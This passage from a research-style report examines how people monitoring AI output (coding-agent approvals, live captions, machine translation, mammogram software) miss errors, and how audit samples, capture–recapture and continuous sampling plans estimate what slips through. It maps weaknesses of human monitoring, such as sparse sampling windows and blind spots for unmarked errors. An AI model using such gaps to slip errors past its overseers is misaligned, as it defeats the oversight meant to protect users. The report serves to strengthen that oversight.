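But sensible selection can't explain everything, because developers with more reason to be careful reported checking less closely. Wu and colleagues found that 70% of developers who knew of security or privacy problems with agents often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who reported no such knowledge. Developers of safety-critical systems also approved six of the seven types of action without close review more often than other developers did. These are correlations from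 self-reports, and heavy users may both hear of more problems and approve more requests. However, the first difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how much people used agents.

The confidence ratings are stronger evidence that participants misjudged how much their checks could show. Most of those who missed a silent defect were confident in the result, but someone who knowingly skips a check to save time should be less sure.

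Both explanations are therefore probably right about different parts of the problem. Selective checking is a reasonable response to hundreds of mostly harmless requests, and it works when the danger is visible, as with a request to delete a folder. It works badly for silent defects because supervisors have no sign of where to look. Asking them to pay more attention would help little if they then reran the same example. They would need to know which requirements the tests had left out.

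### Time to stop and think

Most of these experiments let people pause, so they don't isolate the effect of time pressure. Coding participants could study the program for as long as they needed, and approval requests stayed open until people answered. In the second and third Magentic-UI studies, the agent had finished before people started checking, and the third had only a soft limit of five minutes per answer. The first study was closer to live monitoring because participants watched several tasks at once, but it didn't compare speeds.

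The results show that people miss plausible errors even without time pressure. When an agent pauses for approval, many people don't use the time, or they investigate the wrong thing. We don't know how many more errors they would miss if the agent carried on without waiting. The successful participants in *Looks Fine to Me* spent almost 11 minutes on one short program, far longer than a live stream would allow.

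The interviews by Salerno and colleagues suggest that deadlines can have a similar effect to a fast stream. One developer described having three hours to deliver some work and deciding, "I'm not going to read anything", even though the agent would have waited.

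## Does marking doubtful output help the reviewer?

People who supervise coding agents often miss silent defects because nothing shows them where to look. Software can show them by marking the output most likely to be wrong. This helps people find the marked errors, but they may then miss more of the unmarked ones. In a live test with captions, marking made no measurable difference to the total number of errors people found.

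### Where the marks come from

The easiest marks to produce use the speech recogniser's own *confidence score*, a number between 0 and 1 for each word. In one common method, the recogniser assigns a probability to each word that might fit a stretch of sound, and the probabilities add up to 1. If "fifty" gets 0.55 and "fifteen" gets 0.40, the caption shows "fifty" with a confidence of 0.55. Software that underlines every word with a confidence below 0.7 would underline "fifty".

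The score only shows how much more likely the recogniser rated the chosen word than the alternatives. If a speaker names an obscure drug that was absent from the training data, the recogniser may choose a familiar word that sounds similar. With no close alternative, that word may score 0.98 and get no underline. Modern recognisers are especially prone to giving wrong words high scores. A missing word usually has no score, so if the recogniser drops a "not", there is nothing to underline.

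Kuhn, Kersken and Zimmermann (2025), in *Evaluating ASR Confidence Scores for Automated Error Detection in User-Assisted Correction Interfaces*, tested confidence scores from nine recognisers on 90 English recordings. They marked words that scored below a threshold and used the best threshold for each transcript, which requires already knowing where the errors are. Even so, the marks covered only 36% to 64% of the errors, depending on the recogniser, and about half of the marks fell on correct words. These figures exclude words the recognisers left out, which made up roughly one error in six, judging by the reported error rates.

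A *quality-estimation model* is a separate program that reads a translation alongside its source and predicts which words are wrong. Developers train it on translations in which people have marked the errors. It can mark a word that the translation software scored highly, but it also makes mistakes.

A second AI can also process the source independently, and software can mark where the two versions differ. If one speech recogniser outputs "fifty" with high confidence and the other outputs "fifteen", the software marks the word. This method misses an error when poor audio causes both systems to make it.

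### Marks in a live stream

Kuhn and colleagues had 36 native German speakers correct three short transcripts in real time, without replaying the audio. One transcript had no marks, one had wavy underlines on about 4% of its words, and one had them on 13% to 21%. They reduced the word error rate by 47% with no underlines, 48% with few and 45% with many. These differences are small enough to be due to chance.

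Each person removed a larger share of errors than the groups of three did in the earlier German experiment. These transcripts had fewer errors to begin with, and the display highlighted each word as the speaker said it, which probably helped editors keep their place.

When underlines were sparse, the odds that editors would change an error were 2.6 times higher if it was underlined. Yet they corrected no more errors overall. The marks may have drawn attention away from other errors or fallen mostly on errors that editors would have corrected anyway, but the results don't show which. When underlines were frequent, editors were not reliably more likely to change the marked errors. Of the 16 people who commented on the marks, ten found them irritating and seven said they ignored them after a while.

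### Marks without time pressure

An older experiment shows that marks can help with some errors and hurt with others. *On the Benefits of Confidence Visualization in Speech Recognition* (Vertanen and Kristensson, 2008) asked 16 people to dictate short paragraphs and then click on every recognition error. A click corrected the word automatically, so the experiment measured only whether people noticed errors. For half of the paragraphs, the software underlined doubtful words in red, with a stronger colour for lower confidence. It could also mark a gap where a word might be missing.

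| | Found without underlining | Found with underlining |
|---|---|---|
| Errors with low confidence, which the software could underline | 81% | 92% |
| Errors with high confidence, which had no visible underline | 82% | 71% |
| All errors | 81% | 84% |

Only the improvement in the first row was statistically reliable. The drop in the second row was as large but could be due to chance. People took about as long with the underlines as without them, and clicked on no more of the correct words.

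Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues (2025), in *QE4PE*, ran a much longer test with professional translators. In the main task, 24 of them edited 64 machine-translated documents at their own pace, half from English into Italian and half into Dutch. Six worked without marks, and six worked with each of three kinds:

- marks from a quality-estimation model
- marks where the translation software's probabilities varied most when the researchers reran it with random parts of its network switched off
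- marks where at least two of three other professionals had changed the text

The researchers planted 13 critical errors, such as swapped numbers and a missing negation. Translators who saw no marks corrected 44% of these errors, while those who saw marks corrected 60% to 63%, depending on the kind of mark.

The results for individual errors make it less clear that the marks were responsible. The marks based on other professionals' edits did not cover one corrupted acronym in either language, yet 58% of translators with these marks corrected it, compared with 0% of those without marks. Both automatic methods marked the missing negation in both languages, but only 33% and 50% of the translators who used them restored it, compared with 50% of those without marks. The quality-estimation model did not mark a phrase that the researchers had added, and only half of the translators who used the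 model removed it, compared with all six of those without marks.

The translators' other work doesn't show a consistent benefit either. Graders checked 148 segments for major errors that remained after editing:

| Average major errors left | Italian | Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| No marks | 19 | 24 |
| Quality-estimation model | 28 | 30 |
| Translation software's uncertainty | 42 | 18 |
| Other professionals' edits | 6 | 32 |

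Each figure comes from three translators, so differences in their skill could explain much of the variation. The marks did not consistently save time, and most translators said the marks hadn't helped them find errors they would otherwise have missed.

### What happens to unmarked targets

Mammogram experiments measure this side effect more directly. Computer-aided detection software draws boxes around areas of a mammogram that might contain a tumour. Kunar, Watson and colleagues (2017) simulated such software and had 24 people search 5,000 images, 2% of which contained a tumour. The box surrounded the tumour in 60 of these 100 images, appeared in the wrong place in 20, and was missing from the other 20.

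People missed 5.6% of the tumours inside a box, 14.8% of those in images with a box elsewhere, and 25.8% of those in images without a box. A separate group that never saw boxes missed 10.2%. The people who saw boxes missed about 11.5% of the 100 tumours on average, so the boxes did not reduce misses overall.

The group with boxes also searched five times as many images, so fatigue may explain some of the difference. But when half of the images contained a tumour, people missed only 1.7% of the tumours without a box. Marks may therefore interfere most with finding unmarked errors when errors are rare, which is the usual situation for someone reviewing good AI output.

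Clinical results are more favourable to AI. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* (2025) reports that in a German study of about 463,000 women, screening with AI found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 screens, compared with 5.7 without it, and the recall rate hardly changed. Good marking can evidently be part of a system that finds more cancers. But the higher detection rate doesn't show whether readers became more likely to miss cancers that the software failed to mark.

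### When catching more errors is a bad bargain

Suppose a stream contains 20 errors, and a reviewer without marks catches 60% of them. Software then marks 14 of the errors and 40 correct segments. The reviewer now catches 90% of the marked errors, but may pay less attention to everything else:

| Errors caught | No marks | Marks, same attention elsewhere | Marks, less attention elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
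| Of the 14 marked errors | 8.4 | 12.6 | 12.6 |
| Of the 6 unmarked errors | 3.6 | 3.6 | 1.8 |
| Total | 12 | 16.2 | 14.4 |

In the last column, the reviewer's hit rate for unmarked errors falls from 60% to 30%, but the total number of errors caught is still higher than without marks. It would be higher even if the reviewer ignored all unmarked output, because the marked errors alone contribute 12.6. An organisation that counted only the total would not notice that the reviewer was catching fewer of the unmarked errors.

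The reviewer in the last column catches 4.2 more marked errors and 1.8 fewer unmarked ones than with no marks. Marking therefore does more harm than good if an unmarked error is, on average, more than 2.3 times as harmful as a marked one. If the marked errors are all minor and the unmarked ones all serious, marking lowers the weighted total of errors caught from 5.7 to 4.95 points with the NER weights (0.25 for minor errors and 1 for serious ones), and from 98.4 to 57.6 points with the MQM weights (1 and 25).

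Marks based on confidence scores could easily tend to flag nonsense and miss believable errors, because a nonsensical phrase is often improbable, while a believable wrong number may score as high as the right one. Real marks are unlikely to divide errors that neatly, and none of these experiments compared marked and unmarked errors by severity.

### The cost of false marks

If the reviewer takes 3 seconds to dismiss each of the 40 false marks, they spend two minutes on them in total. That hardly matters in an hour-long stream, but it is a fifth of a ten-minute one.

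Recordings in the dataset for the caption experiment by Kuhn and colleagues averaged about 155 words a minute. Underlining 4% of those words produces about six marks a minute, and underlining 13% to 21% produces 20 to 33. If each mark takes an extra 2 seconds to check, checking takes about 12 seconds of every minute at the lower density and 40 to 65 seconds at the higher. A live monitor who checked every mark at the higher density could fall behind even without making any corrections.

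False marks can also make people doubt good output. In an experiment in *Automation bias in teachers' evaluation of student writing* (2026), teachers gave writing lower scores for language when AI-detection reports highlighted ordinary, faultless sentences in red. Specialists may accept false marks too. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (2026), when the AI marked harmless findings, the second reader corrected it on only 9 of 42 masses but on 29 of 46 large calcium deposits.

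### Looking first, then seeing the marks

Reviewers may rely less on marks if they have to reach their own judgement first. In *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, Kunar (2022) had 20 people search mammograms with the help of computer-generated boxes marking possible tumours. They missed 29% of tumours when the boxes were there from the start, but 21% when they answered before seeing the boxes. False alarms did not measurably increase. The improvement came mainly from images with a box in the wrong place. When the box was right, people missed 11% of tumours if they saw it after answering, compared with 6% if they saw it from the start.

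In another experiment, people missed 32% of tumours when they had to ask to see the boxes, compared with 26% when the boxes appeared automatically. They asked for the boxes on only 34% of images, but they also raised fewer false alarms than when the boxes were automatic.

Warning people that marks are unreliable may not help either. In *Increasing transparency of computer-aided detection impairs decision-making in visual search*, Kunar, Montana and Watson (2024) tested 645 people, some of whom used simulated software that correctly marked 33%, 67% or 83% of tumours. Telling people the percentage did not reduce misses, and it increased false alarms with the two less accurate versions. No version reliably reduced misses compared with no marks, but the most accurate one improved sensitivity.

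A caption system could copy the better arrangement by showing the monitor each caption unmarked, then adding the marks a second or two later. Kunar's participants needed only about half a second for their second look, but they still had the mammogram in front of them. A caption monitor would have to remember or replay the speech.

### Filling gaps automatically

Some systems replace doubtful text instead of marking it. *CARTGPT*, by Wu, Kleiver and Jain, describes one for professional captioners who type live speech on a shorthand keyboard. The system searches their captions for notes such as "inaudible" and for stray key codes from mistyped words. GPT-4 then replaces each one, using an automatic transcript of the same speech and the two most recent paragraphs of captions.

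The system raised accuracy from 83.4% to 89.0% on about 40 hours of recordings with added background noise, removing about a third of the errors. In a preliminary live trial, three deaf or hard-of-hearing people rated their comprehension at 4.3 out of 5 with the completed captions and 3.7 without. The captioner doesn't review the changes, though the researchers suggest letting captioners accept or reject them in future.

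The system leaves believable typing errors alone because nothing in the text identifies them. In one example, a wrong key turned "Labrador" into "Lab board of directors". Filling gaps may also create errors that are harder to detect. A reader who sees "inaudible" knows that something is missing, but a wrong guess in its place may look normal. Marking the words GPT-4 supplied would at least show the reader where the gaps were.

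### Marking by potential harm

Software could instead mark the words that would do the most damage if they were wrong, regardless of the recogniser's confidence scores. It might underline every number, name, negation and dose. It would then underline "fifty" despite a high confidence score, but not a low-scoring "well". The monitor would also know which words to listen for before the caption appeared.

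None of these experiments tested marks on doubtful output as it streamed, and the planted errors in *QE4PE* give only weak evidence that marks help. Sarti and colleagues found that translators corrected one wrong number 67% of the time without marks and 83% of the time with each kind of mark. For a pair of swapped numbers, the rate rose from 17% without marks to between 33% and 67% with them. There was no such gain for the missing negation.

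Marking by harm would also produce many marks on correct words. Suppose a speech contains five marked words a minute, and one in 100 is wrong. In an hour, the monitor would see 300 marks but only three errors. Checking every mark for 2 seconds would take a manageable ten minutes in total, but the monitor would again be looking for rare targets and might gradually stop taking the marks seriously.

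A second recogniser could reduce the number of marks, because the software would mark a number or name only where the two transcripts differed. It would show the alternative beside the marked word, such as "fifteen?" next to "fifty", so a monitor who had missed the spoken word would know what to check in a replay. But this method would miss any error that both recognisers made, so an organisation might still mark every dose but only disputed names.

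A second transcript is particularly useful for catching missing negations. If it includes a "not" that the caption leaves out, the software can mark the omission.

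## How many samples does it take to measure serious errors?

Marks, planted errors and second monitors can help people catch more errors, but an organisation that uses them still doesn't know how many serious errors get through. A live monitor's log lists only what the monitor noticed. To find out what was missed, the organisation needs an *audit sample*, a selected part of the stream that someone reviews carefully, usually after release. The review comes too late for the people who saw the errors, but the auditor can use it to estimate how many errors the rest of the stream contains.

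Rarer errors take more samples to measure. About 300 sampled segments without a serious error are enough to show that fewer than 1 in 100 segments contain one. Showing that fewer than 1 in 10,000 contain one takes about 30,000 such samples.

### Ofcom's audit of live subtitles

One of the largest audits of live captions covered British television between 2013 and 2015. After persistent complaints from viewers, Ofcom required the BBC, ITV, Channel 4, Channel 5 and Sky to measure their live subtitles every six months for two years. Ofcom selected extracts from news, entertainment and chat shows, as planned in its *Measuring the quality of live subtitling* (2013). The broadcasters measured speed and delay and counted each type of error, including factually misleading subtitles, and researchers at the University of Roehampton checked their work.

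Some broadcasters wanted Ofcom to do the measuring. Ofcom refused, partly because it thought senior staff would be more likely to read reports that their own company had to produce. The BBC told Ofcom that its subtitling contractor already reported accuracy every month, with service credits as an incentive. This gave the contractor a reason to grade its own work generously, so the outside check was important.

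Ofcom (2014) reports that the first round covered ten-minute clips from 60 programmes, with about 103,000 words and almost 15,000 subtitles. *Accessing communication* (Romero-Fresco, 2016) gives a total of 300 programmes and 78,000 subtitles for the whole exercise. Romero-Fresco and Fresno report an average accuracy of 98.4% on the NER scale, slightly above the 98% threshold.

In the third round, in late 2014, only 77% of the programmes reached the 98% threshold, compared with 76% a year earlier. Nearly all the programmes had short bursts of subtitles faster than 200 words a minute. When Ofcom counted those bursts as errors, 68% of the programmes scored below 98%.

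The audit led to discussions and trials. The Limping Chicken's *Ofcom publishes fourth report into live subtitles, saying delay is too long* (2015) reports that the BBC planned to use existing delays in its transmission system to bring subtitles closer to the speech, and that Channel 4 would test the same method. Ofcom planned more research with viewers before deciding whether to change its rules. Ofcom's *Statement on Ensuring the quality of TV and on demand services* later recommended that providers monitor quality before and after transmission. A draft Ofcom code would also require the largest streaming services to report on subtitle accuracy every year.

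The audit is less informative about serious errors than its size suggests. Its headline results were accuracy percentages, speeds and delays, and captions can have a good NER percentage and still contain many serious errors. Ofcom also acknowledged that its "dipstick" samples would not represent all output. Several organisations had asked it to include sport, but it kept to its original three genres at first. Respeakers did badly on sport in the later Sky test, so leaving it out may have raised the average. In Canada, broadcasters choose their own samples within limits set by the regulator, so they could favour programmes that are easy to caption.

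The rate of serious errors is also hard to measure because even an hour of captions contains few of them. In 2020 Romero-Fresco and Fresno compared an hour of captions from each of three methods. Stenographers made 307 errors, respeakers made 438, and software made 1,295. About 4% of the stenographers' errors were serious, compared with 3% of the respeakers' and 1% of the software's, so each method made roughly a dozen serious errors. These counts are too small to show which method is safest. A method that averages 12 serious errors an hour could easily produce 6 in one hour and 19 in another.

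### What a clean sample shows

Suppose an auditor checks 300 randomly chosen segments and finds no serious error. The best single estimate of the error rate is zero, but the auditor may have been lucky. If a share *p* of all segments contain a serious error, the chance that *n* random segments are all clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3 / n

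The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this shortcut the *rule of three*. For 300 segments it gives 1%, and the exact formula gives 0.99%. Medical researchers use the same calculation when no patient in a small trial has a particular side effect, as in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies it to tests in which people try to get harmful output from an AI model. The first two columns below follow Kaur's figures, and the third converts them to captions that arrive every 5 seconds:

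| Error rate to rule out | Clean segments needed | Length of captions to review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 25 minutes |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4.2 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 42 hours |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | 416 hours |

Lowering the limit tenfold takes ten times as much work. If careful review takes 30 seconds a segment, checking 30,000 segments takes 250 hours. Even these limits are not especially strict. At a rate of 1%, a serious error occurs about every eight minutes. A rate of one in 10,000 still means one about every 14 hours, or more than one a day on a channel that broadcasts around the clock.

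The 95% means that if the true rate were 1% or higher, no more than about 5% of samples of 300 would be clean. It does not mean there is a 95% chance that the true rate is below 1%. A clean sample is also weak evidence that errors are very rare. If one segment in 1,000 had a serious error, 74% of samples of 300 would be clean.

The auditor has to fix the sample size before starting. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026), which uses the same limit for software that detects AI-written text, warns that deciding when to stop an audit based on its results requires a different method. For example, if the true rate were 1% and an auditor started again with a new sample whenever an error turned up, ten attempts would have about a 40% chance of producing at least one clean sample of 300. An auditor who finds one error in the original 300 should report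 it, with an estimate of 0.33% and an upper limit of about 1.6%.

### When errors come in clusters

The rule of three assumes that every segment provides independent evidence, but caption errors often cluster. If the software can't recognise a politician's name, it may get the name wrong every time a presenter says it. Liu and Peng (2019), in *Statistical Testing on ASR Performance via Blockwise Bootstrap*, note that a speech recogniser's performance on different utterances by the same speaker can be correlated. An auditor who checks 100 segments from one clear speaker therefore learns little about how accurate the captions are for other speakers.

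Survey statisticians measure this loss with the *design effect*, which *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) applies to AI classifiers:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

*m* is the average number of segments reviewed per cluster, such as a speaker or a programme. The *intraclass correlation*, ρ, is the share of the variation due to differences between clusters. Dividing the number of segments by the design effect gives the *effective sample size*, the number of independent segments that would be equally informative. If ρ is 0, every segment counts in full. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) explains that a whole cluster counts as one observation when ρ is 1.

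*Who Gets Named* (2026) analysed 2,400 AI answers, an average of 20 for each prompt. Answers to the same prompt were correlated (ρ = 0.258), which gave a design effect of 5.9. The 2,400 answers therefore provided only as much statistical information as 407 independent answers.

For captions, suppose that ρ is 0.1 and that an auditor again finds no error in 300 segments. The result depends heavily on how many programmes the segments come from:

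| Source of the 300 segments | Design effect | Effective sample size | Approximate 95% upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 programmes, 1 segment each | 1 | 300 | 1% |
| 30 programmes, 10 segments each | 1.9 | 158 | 1.9% |
| 3 programmes, 100 segments each | 10.9 | 28 | 10% |

Ofcom's extracts contained about 260 subtitles each. If ρ were only 0.02, the 78,000 subtitles would give about as much information as 12,600 independent ones. Shorter extracts from more programmes would have given more information for the same amount of reviewing, although an assessor needs to hear enough of each programme to follow it.

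The limits in the table are rough. Kaur recommends reporting a limit from a statistical model that includes the correlation directly, because the usual formula is not designed for an effective sample size. Liu and Peng estimate the uncertainty by dividing the recordings into blocks of related utterances, repeatedly drawing blocks at random, and recalculating the result each time. But their method can't put a limit on the error rate after a clean audit, because every redrawn sample would be clean too.

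### Why one error can dominate an estimate

Auditors often want to review more of the segments where a mistake would be serious. In a *stratified sample*, they divide the stream into groups, or strata, and sample each one separately. They can then sample a small group more heavily and still estimate the total, as long as they weight the results.

Suppose a stream has 100,000 segments, 2,000 of which contain a number, a name or a negation. An auditor reviews 500 randomly chosen segments from each group:

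| | Numbers, names or negations | Other segments |
|---|---|---|
| Segments in the stream | 2,000 | 98,000 |
| Segments reviewed | 500 | 500 |
| Serious errors found | 10 | 1 |
| Weight of each reviewed segment | 2,000 / 500 = 4 | 98,000 / 500 = 196 |
| Estimated serious errors | 10 × 4 = 40 | 1 × 196 = 196 |
| 95% interval for that estimate | 19 to 73 | 5 to 1,090 |

The estimate for the whole stream is 40 + 196 = 236 serious errors. Without weights, the auditor would extrapolate from 11 errors in 1,000 segments to about 1,100 in the stream, which is too high because the sample deliberately overrepresented risky segments.

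The one error among the ordinary segments accounts for 83% of the estimate. If the auditor had happened to pick an error-free segment instead, the estimate would have been 40. With two errors, it would have been 432. Nearly all the uncertainty also comes from the ordinary segments, as the intervals show. Even if that sample had contained no errors, the upper limit on the error rate would be 3/500 by the rule of three, or 0.6%, which is 588 errors in 98,000 segments.

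Reviewing all 2,000 risky segments would give an exact count for that group, assuming the auditor missed nothing, but would barely improve the estimate of the total. The auditor would have to review around 7,400 ordinary segments to reduce that estimate's standard error (a measure of the typical chance error) from about 196 to 50. Most of the work would be checking segments that are almost certainly correct. An organisation that mainly wants to find and fix errors would divide the work very differently, since the risky segments in this sample had ten times as many errors.

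The large weight also magnifies the effect of false alarms. If the one ordinary error is actually a correct caption that the auditor misunderstood, the estimate falls by 196. A second person should therefore check every serious error the auditor reports, which takes little time when there are only 11.

### When the auditor misses errors

Auditors don't face the time pressure of live monitoring, but they can still miss errors, as the professional translators did when they worked at their own pace. The medical guide *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly researchers looked for side effects before accepting a report that there were none. The same question applies to an audit that finds no errors.

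If auditors detect 60% of serious errors and the true rate is *p*, they will report errors in a share 0.6 × p of the segments. A clean sample of 300 limits that reported rate to 1%, so the limit for the true rate is:

1% / 0.6 ≈ 1.7%

The auditors would need 500 clean segments to bring the limit back to 1%. If they detect 60% of the errors in both groups, the same correction raises the stratified estimate from 236 errors to about 393. But they may well detect a smaller share in one group. An auditor who pays special attention to numbers could catch most wrong numbers but overlook a misleading phrase in the other group, where each missed error lowers the estimate by 196.

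An organisation can estimate the detection rate by planting errors in copies of the audit material. Kaur recommends a similar check for AI safety tests, where testers first try their method on a model known to have the harmful capability, and finds that almost no laboratories report the result. The estimate is imprecise if too few errors are planted. If auditors find 30 out of 50, the estimated detection rate is 60%, but the 95% interval runs from about 45% to 74%, so the corrected limit could be between 1.4% and 2.2%. If the planted errors are more obvious than the real ones, the true detection rate will be lower than the estimate.

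### Estimating what two reviewers both missed

A second reviewer lets you estimate how many errors were missed without planting any. Suppose Ana and Ben independently review the same material. Ana finds 30 serious errors and Ben finds 24, including 18 that Ana also found. Together they have found 30 + 24 − 18 = 36 different errors.

Ben found 18 of Ana's 30 errors, which suggests that he detects 60% of all errors. If his 24 errors are 60% of the total, then the total is 40:

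estimated total = 30 × 24 / 18 = 40

Starting from Ben's errors gives the same answer. Ana found 18 of his 24, or 75%, and her total of 30 is 75% of 40. Together they found 36 different errors, so they probably missed about four. Ecologists use this method, called *capture–recapture*, to estimate animal populations. They catch and mark some animals, release them, and later see how many of a second catch have marks.

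The method assumes that an error Ana found is no easier for Ben to find than one she missed. In practice, some errors are easier for everyone. Suppose the material contains 60 serious errors, and 20 are so believable that neither reviewer could notice them. Ana and Ben find 75% and 60% of the other 40, which produces the same counts of 30, 24 and 18. The formula still gives 40, because the 20 undetected errors don't affect any of those counts.

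Even partial blind spots can distort the result if the reviewers share them. If there are 40 easy errors that each reviewer finds 90% of the time, and 40 hard ones that each finds 20% of the time, each reviewer finds about 44 errors, and about 34 of those are found by both. The formula then gives about 57 errors when there are 80. The reviewers agree on most of what they find, which makes both look more thorough than they are.

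Reviewers who discuss the material or see each other's notes will also find more of the same errors, which makes the estimate too low. If they instead divide the work, with Ana concentrating on numbers and Ben on missing negations, they may find many errors but few in common, and the formula will give too high a total. To estimate the total, reviewers should therefore work separately and look for the same kinds of error.

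If an organisation uses AI for the second review, running the same model several times does not provide several independent reviews. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) applies the design effect to repeated judgements by language models. If ten judgements of a segment had a correlation (ρ) of 0.5, they would be worth fewer than two independent ones. The paper calculates the correlation separately for correct and incorrect items, because a model that judged every item accurately would otherwise appear to make highly correlated mistakes just by giving the same right answer each time.

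A person and a model may share fewer blind spots than two people with the same training, but they could still share some. Planting believable errors and counting how many both reviewers miss would show how much their blind spots overlap. If each finds 60% of the planted errors and their misses are unrelated, about 16% should get past both. If 30% get past both, the two-reviewer estimate of the number of real errors is probably too low.

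## Which parts of a stream should be reviewed when not all can be?

If a channel shows a caption every 5 seconds and careful review takes 30 seconds a caption, one reviewer can cover only a sixth of the captions. The organisation has to choose which captions to review, and whether to review each one before or after it goes out.

### When there is more output than review time

Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, writes the limit as:

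V × L ≤ C

V is the number of outputs in a period, L is the reviewer time each one needs, and C is the reviewer time available. When V × L is greater than C, reviewers have to skip some outputs or check each one less thoroughly. The *coverage ratio*, C / (V × L), is the share they can check properly. In the caption example, it is one sixth.

An organisation can exceed the limit without noticing. If reviewers check *V* outputs, of which a share *p* are wrong, and detect a share *d* of the errors, they find V × p × d errors and miss V × p × (1 − d). Suppose they check 1,000 outputs, of which 1% are wrong, and detect 60% of the errors, so they find six and miss four. If the volume doubles and the rush halves their detection rate, they still find six but miss 14, and a manager who counts only the errors found would see no change.

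Naito calls the constraint an uncalibrated hypothesis, but patent offices provide good evidence that less time leads to more lenient review. In *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant*, Frakes and Wasserman (2014) used data on 1.4 million US applications to follow examiners through promotions that reduced their time per application. For patents on artificial intelligence, examiners at the lowest grade in the study get 45.1 hours per application, and those at the highest get 23.4. As their time fell by about half, examiners searched less for earlier inventions, and the share of applications they granted rose by as much as 9 to 19 percentage points. Owners renewed the resulting patents less often, and later patents cited them less, which suggests that the extra patents were weaker.

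Only some promotions also reduced supervision of the examiner's work, which helped the researchers isolate the effect of time. Examiners must grant a patent unless they can give a reason to refuse it, much as a caption goes out unless the monitor objects. But they spend hours on each application, so the study can't show how much detection falls when a reviewer has 5 seconds instead of 30.

Hiring more reviewers may help only for a while. Naito calculates that if the review load grows by 30% a year, doubling a fixed review capacity postpones the overload by 2.6 years. This argument is about patent offices, courts and journals, which can't control how much people submit. A broadcaster can decide how many channels to caption, although cheap AI output makes it tempting to add more.

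*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) favours concentrating review on fewer cases, because giving every case the same attention leaves less for each one. But thorough review of a random selection isn't necessarily better than a quick look at everything. A reviewer who detects 60% of the errors in a random sixth of the captions finds 10% of all the errors. A 5-second glance at every caption takes the same total time and is better if it detects more than 10%. Thorough review has a clearer advantage when the chosen sixth contains far more than its share of errors. If it contains half of them, the reviewer finds 30% of all the errors.

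### Reviewing more after an error

In 1943 the statistician Harold Dodge proposed a plan for production lines that adjusts the amount of review to recent quality. Hryniewicz (2011), in *Acceptance Sampling of Discrete Continuous Processes*, describes its two steps:

1. Review every item until *i* items in a row are free of errors.
2. Then review only a fraction *f* of the items. After finding any error, go back to step 1.

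The reviewer corrects every error found. If each item has the same chance *p* of being wrong, the long-run share of items reviewed is:

F = f / [f + (1 − f)(1 − p)ⁱ]

The share of items that are still wrong after correction is:

p(1 − F)

Suppose that 1% of captions are wrong, *i* is 100 and *f* is 0.1. A period of full review lasts 173 captions on average, because an error restarts the count. The sampling period that follows lasts 1,000 captions on average, and the reviewer checks 100 of them. Over both periods, the reviewer checks 273 of 1,173 captions, or about 23%, and 0.77% of all captions remain wrong.

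These formulas assume that the reviewer catches every error in the captions they check. If they catch only a share *h*, a missed error looks like a clean caption and counts towards the 100 in a row. Sampling starts too soon and lasts too long. The formulas become:

F = f / [f + (1 − f)(1 − hp)ⁱ]

share still wrong = p(1 − hF)

With a hit rate of 60%, the reviewer checks only about 17% of the captions, and 0.90% remain wrong. The problem is much worse when the software makes more errors:

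| Captions wrong before review | Reviewer's hit rate | Captions reviewed | Captions still wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100% | 23% | 0.77% |
| 1% | 60% | 17% | 0.90% |
| 5% | 100% | 95% | 0.25% |
| 5% | 60% | 70% | 2.9% |

If the reviewer catches every error, the share of output still wrong never exceeds about 1.1% at any constant error rate, because the plan leads to nearly full review when errors are common. Dodge called this maximum the *average outgoing quality limit*. If the reviewer catches only 60% of errors, there is no such limit, because even full review leaves 40% of them in place.

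An organisation could estimate the hit rate with planted errors and adjust the plan to match. If the hit rate were 60% and 1% of captions had errors, raising *i* from 100 to about 290 would bring the share still wrong after review back to 0.77%. The reviewer would then have to check 39% of the captions instead of 23%.

The plan is also hard to staff. At 30 seconds a caption, one person can review a tenth of the stream in 36 seconds of each minute, but full review takes six people. An average period of full review covers 14 minutes of broadcast and takes 87 minutes of reviewer time. A single reviewer could queue the captions and correct the recording later, but the live audience would already have seen the errors.

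### When errors arrive in bursts

Dodge's formulas assume that the chance of an error is constant and that one error doesn't make another more likely. Derman, Johns and Lieberman define this as *statistical control* in *Continuous Sampling Procedures Without Control*. Caption errors often violate these assumptions because they come in clusters.

In the worst case, every caption is wrong during sampling and every caption is right during full review. With *f* at 0.1, an average of nine wrong captions go out before the reviewer samples one and corrects it, and 100 correct captions follow. That leaves 9 wrong captions in every 110, or 8.2%, even if the reviewer catches every error in the captions they check. Hryniewicz notes that critics consider this case unrealistic, since it would take an "evil demon" who knew when the reviewer was sampling.

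A sudden jump in the error rate is more realistic. Suppose that a new speaker raises the error rate from 1% to 20% during sampling. The chance that the reviewer finds none of the errors in the next N captions is:

(1 − f × h × 20%)ᴺ

If the reviewer catches every error, this chance falls below 5% after 149 captions, or about 12 minutes. If the reviewer catches only 60% of errors, it takes 249 captions, or about 21 minutes, and an interview may be over by then.

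Later versions of the plan handle isolated errors and bursts differently. Hryniewicz considers the immediate return to full review the original plan's weakest point, because it makes inspectors switch back and forth so often. In a 1951 version by Dodge and Torrey, an error triggers full review only if another follows soon afterwards. In another of their versions, the reviewer checks the next four items after finding an error. In one version by Derman and colleagues, the reviewer goes back over the whole segment that contained the faulty item. Checking neighbouring captions makes sense if the same name or speaker caused several errors.

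### Deciding when the evidence is strong enough

Under Dodge's plan, one error is enough reason to change course, although occasional errors are expected even when the error rate holds steady at 1%. In *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, the statistician Abraham Wald (1945) developed a way to weigh each result instead. His *Sequential Method of Sampling for Deciding Between 2 Courses of Action*, also from 1945, presents the general rule. The investigator decides beforehand what risk of each wrong choice is acceptable, then collects cases until the evidence is strong enough to choose. An auditor can therefore check the result after every item, which isn't valid in a test designed for a fixed sample size.

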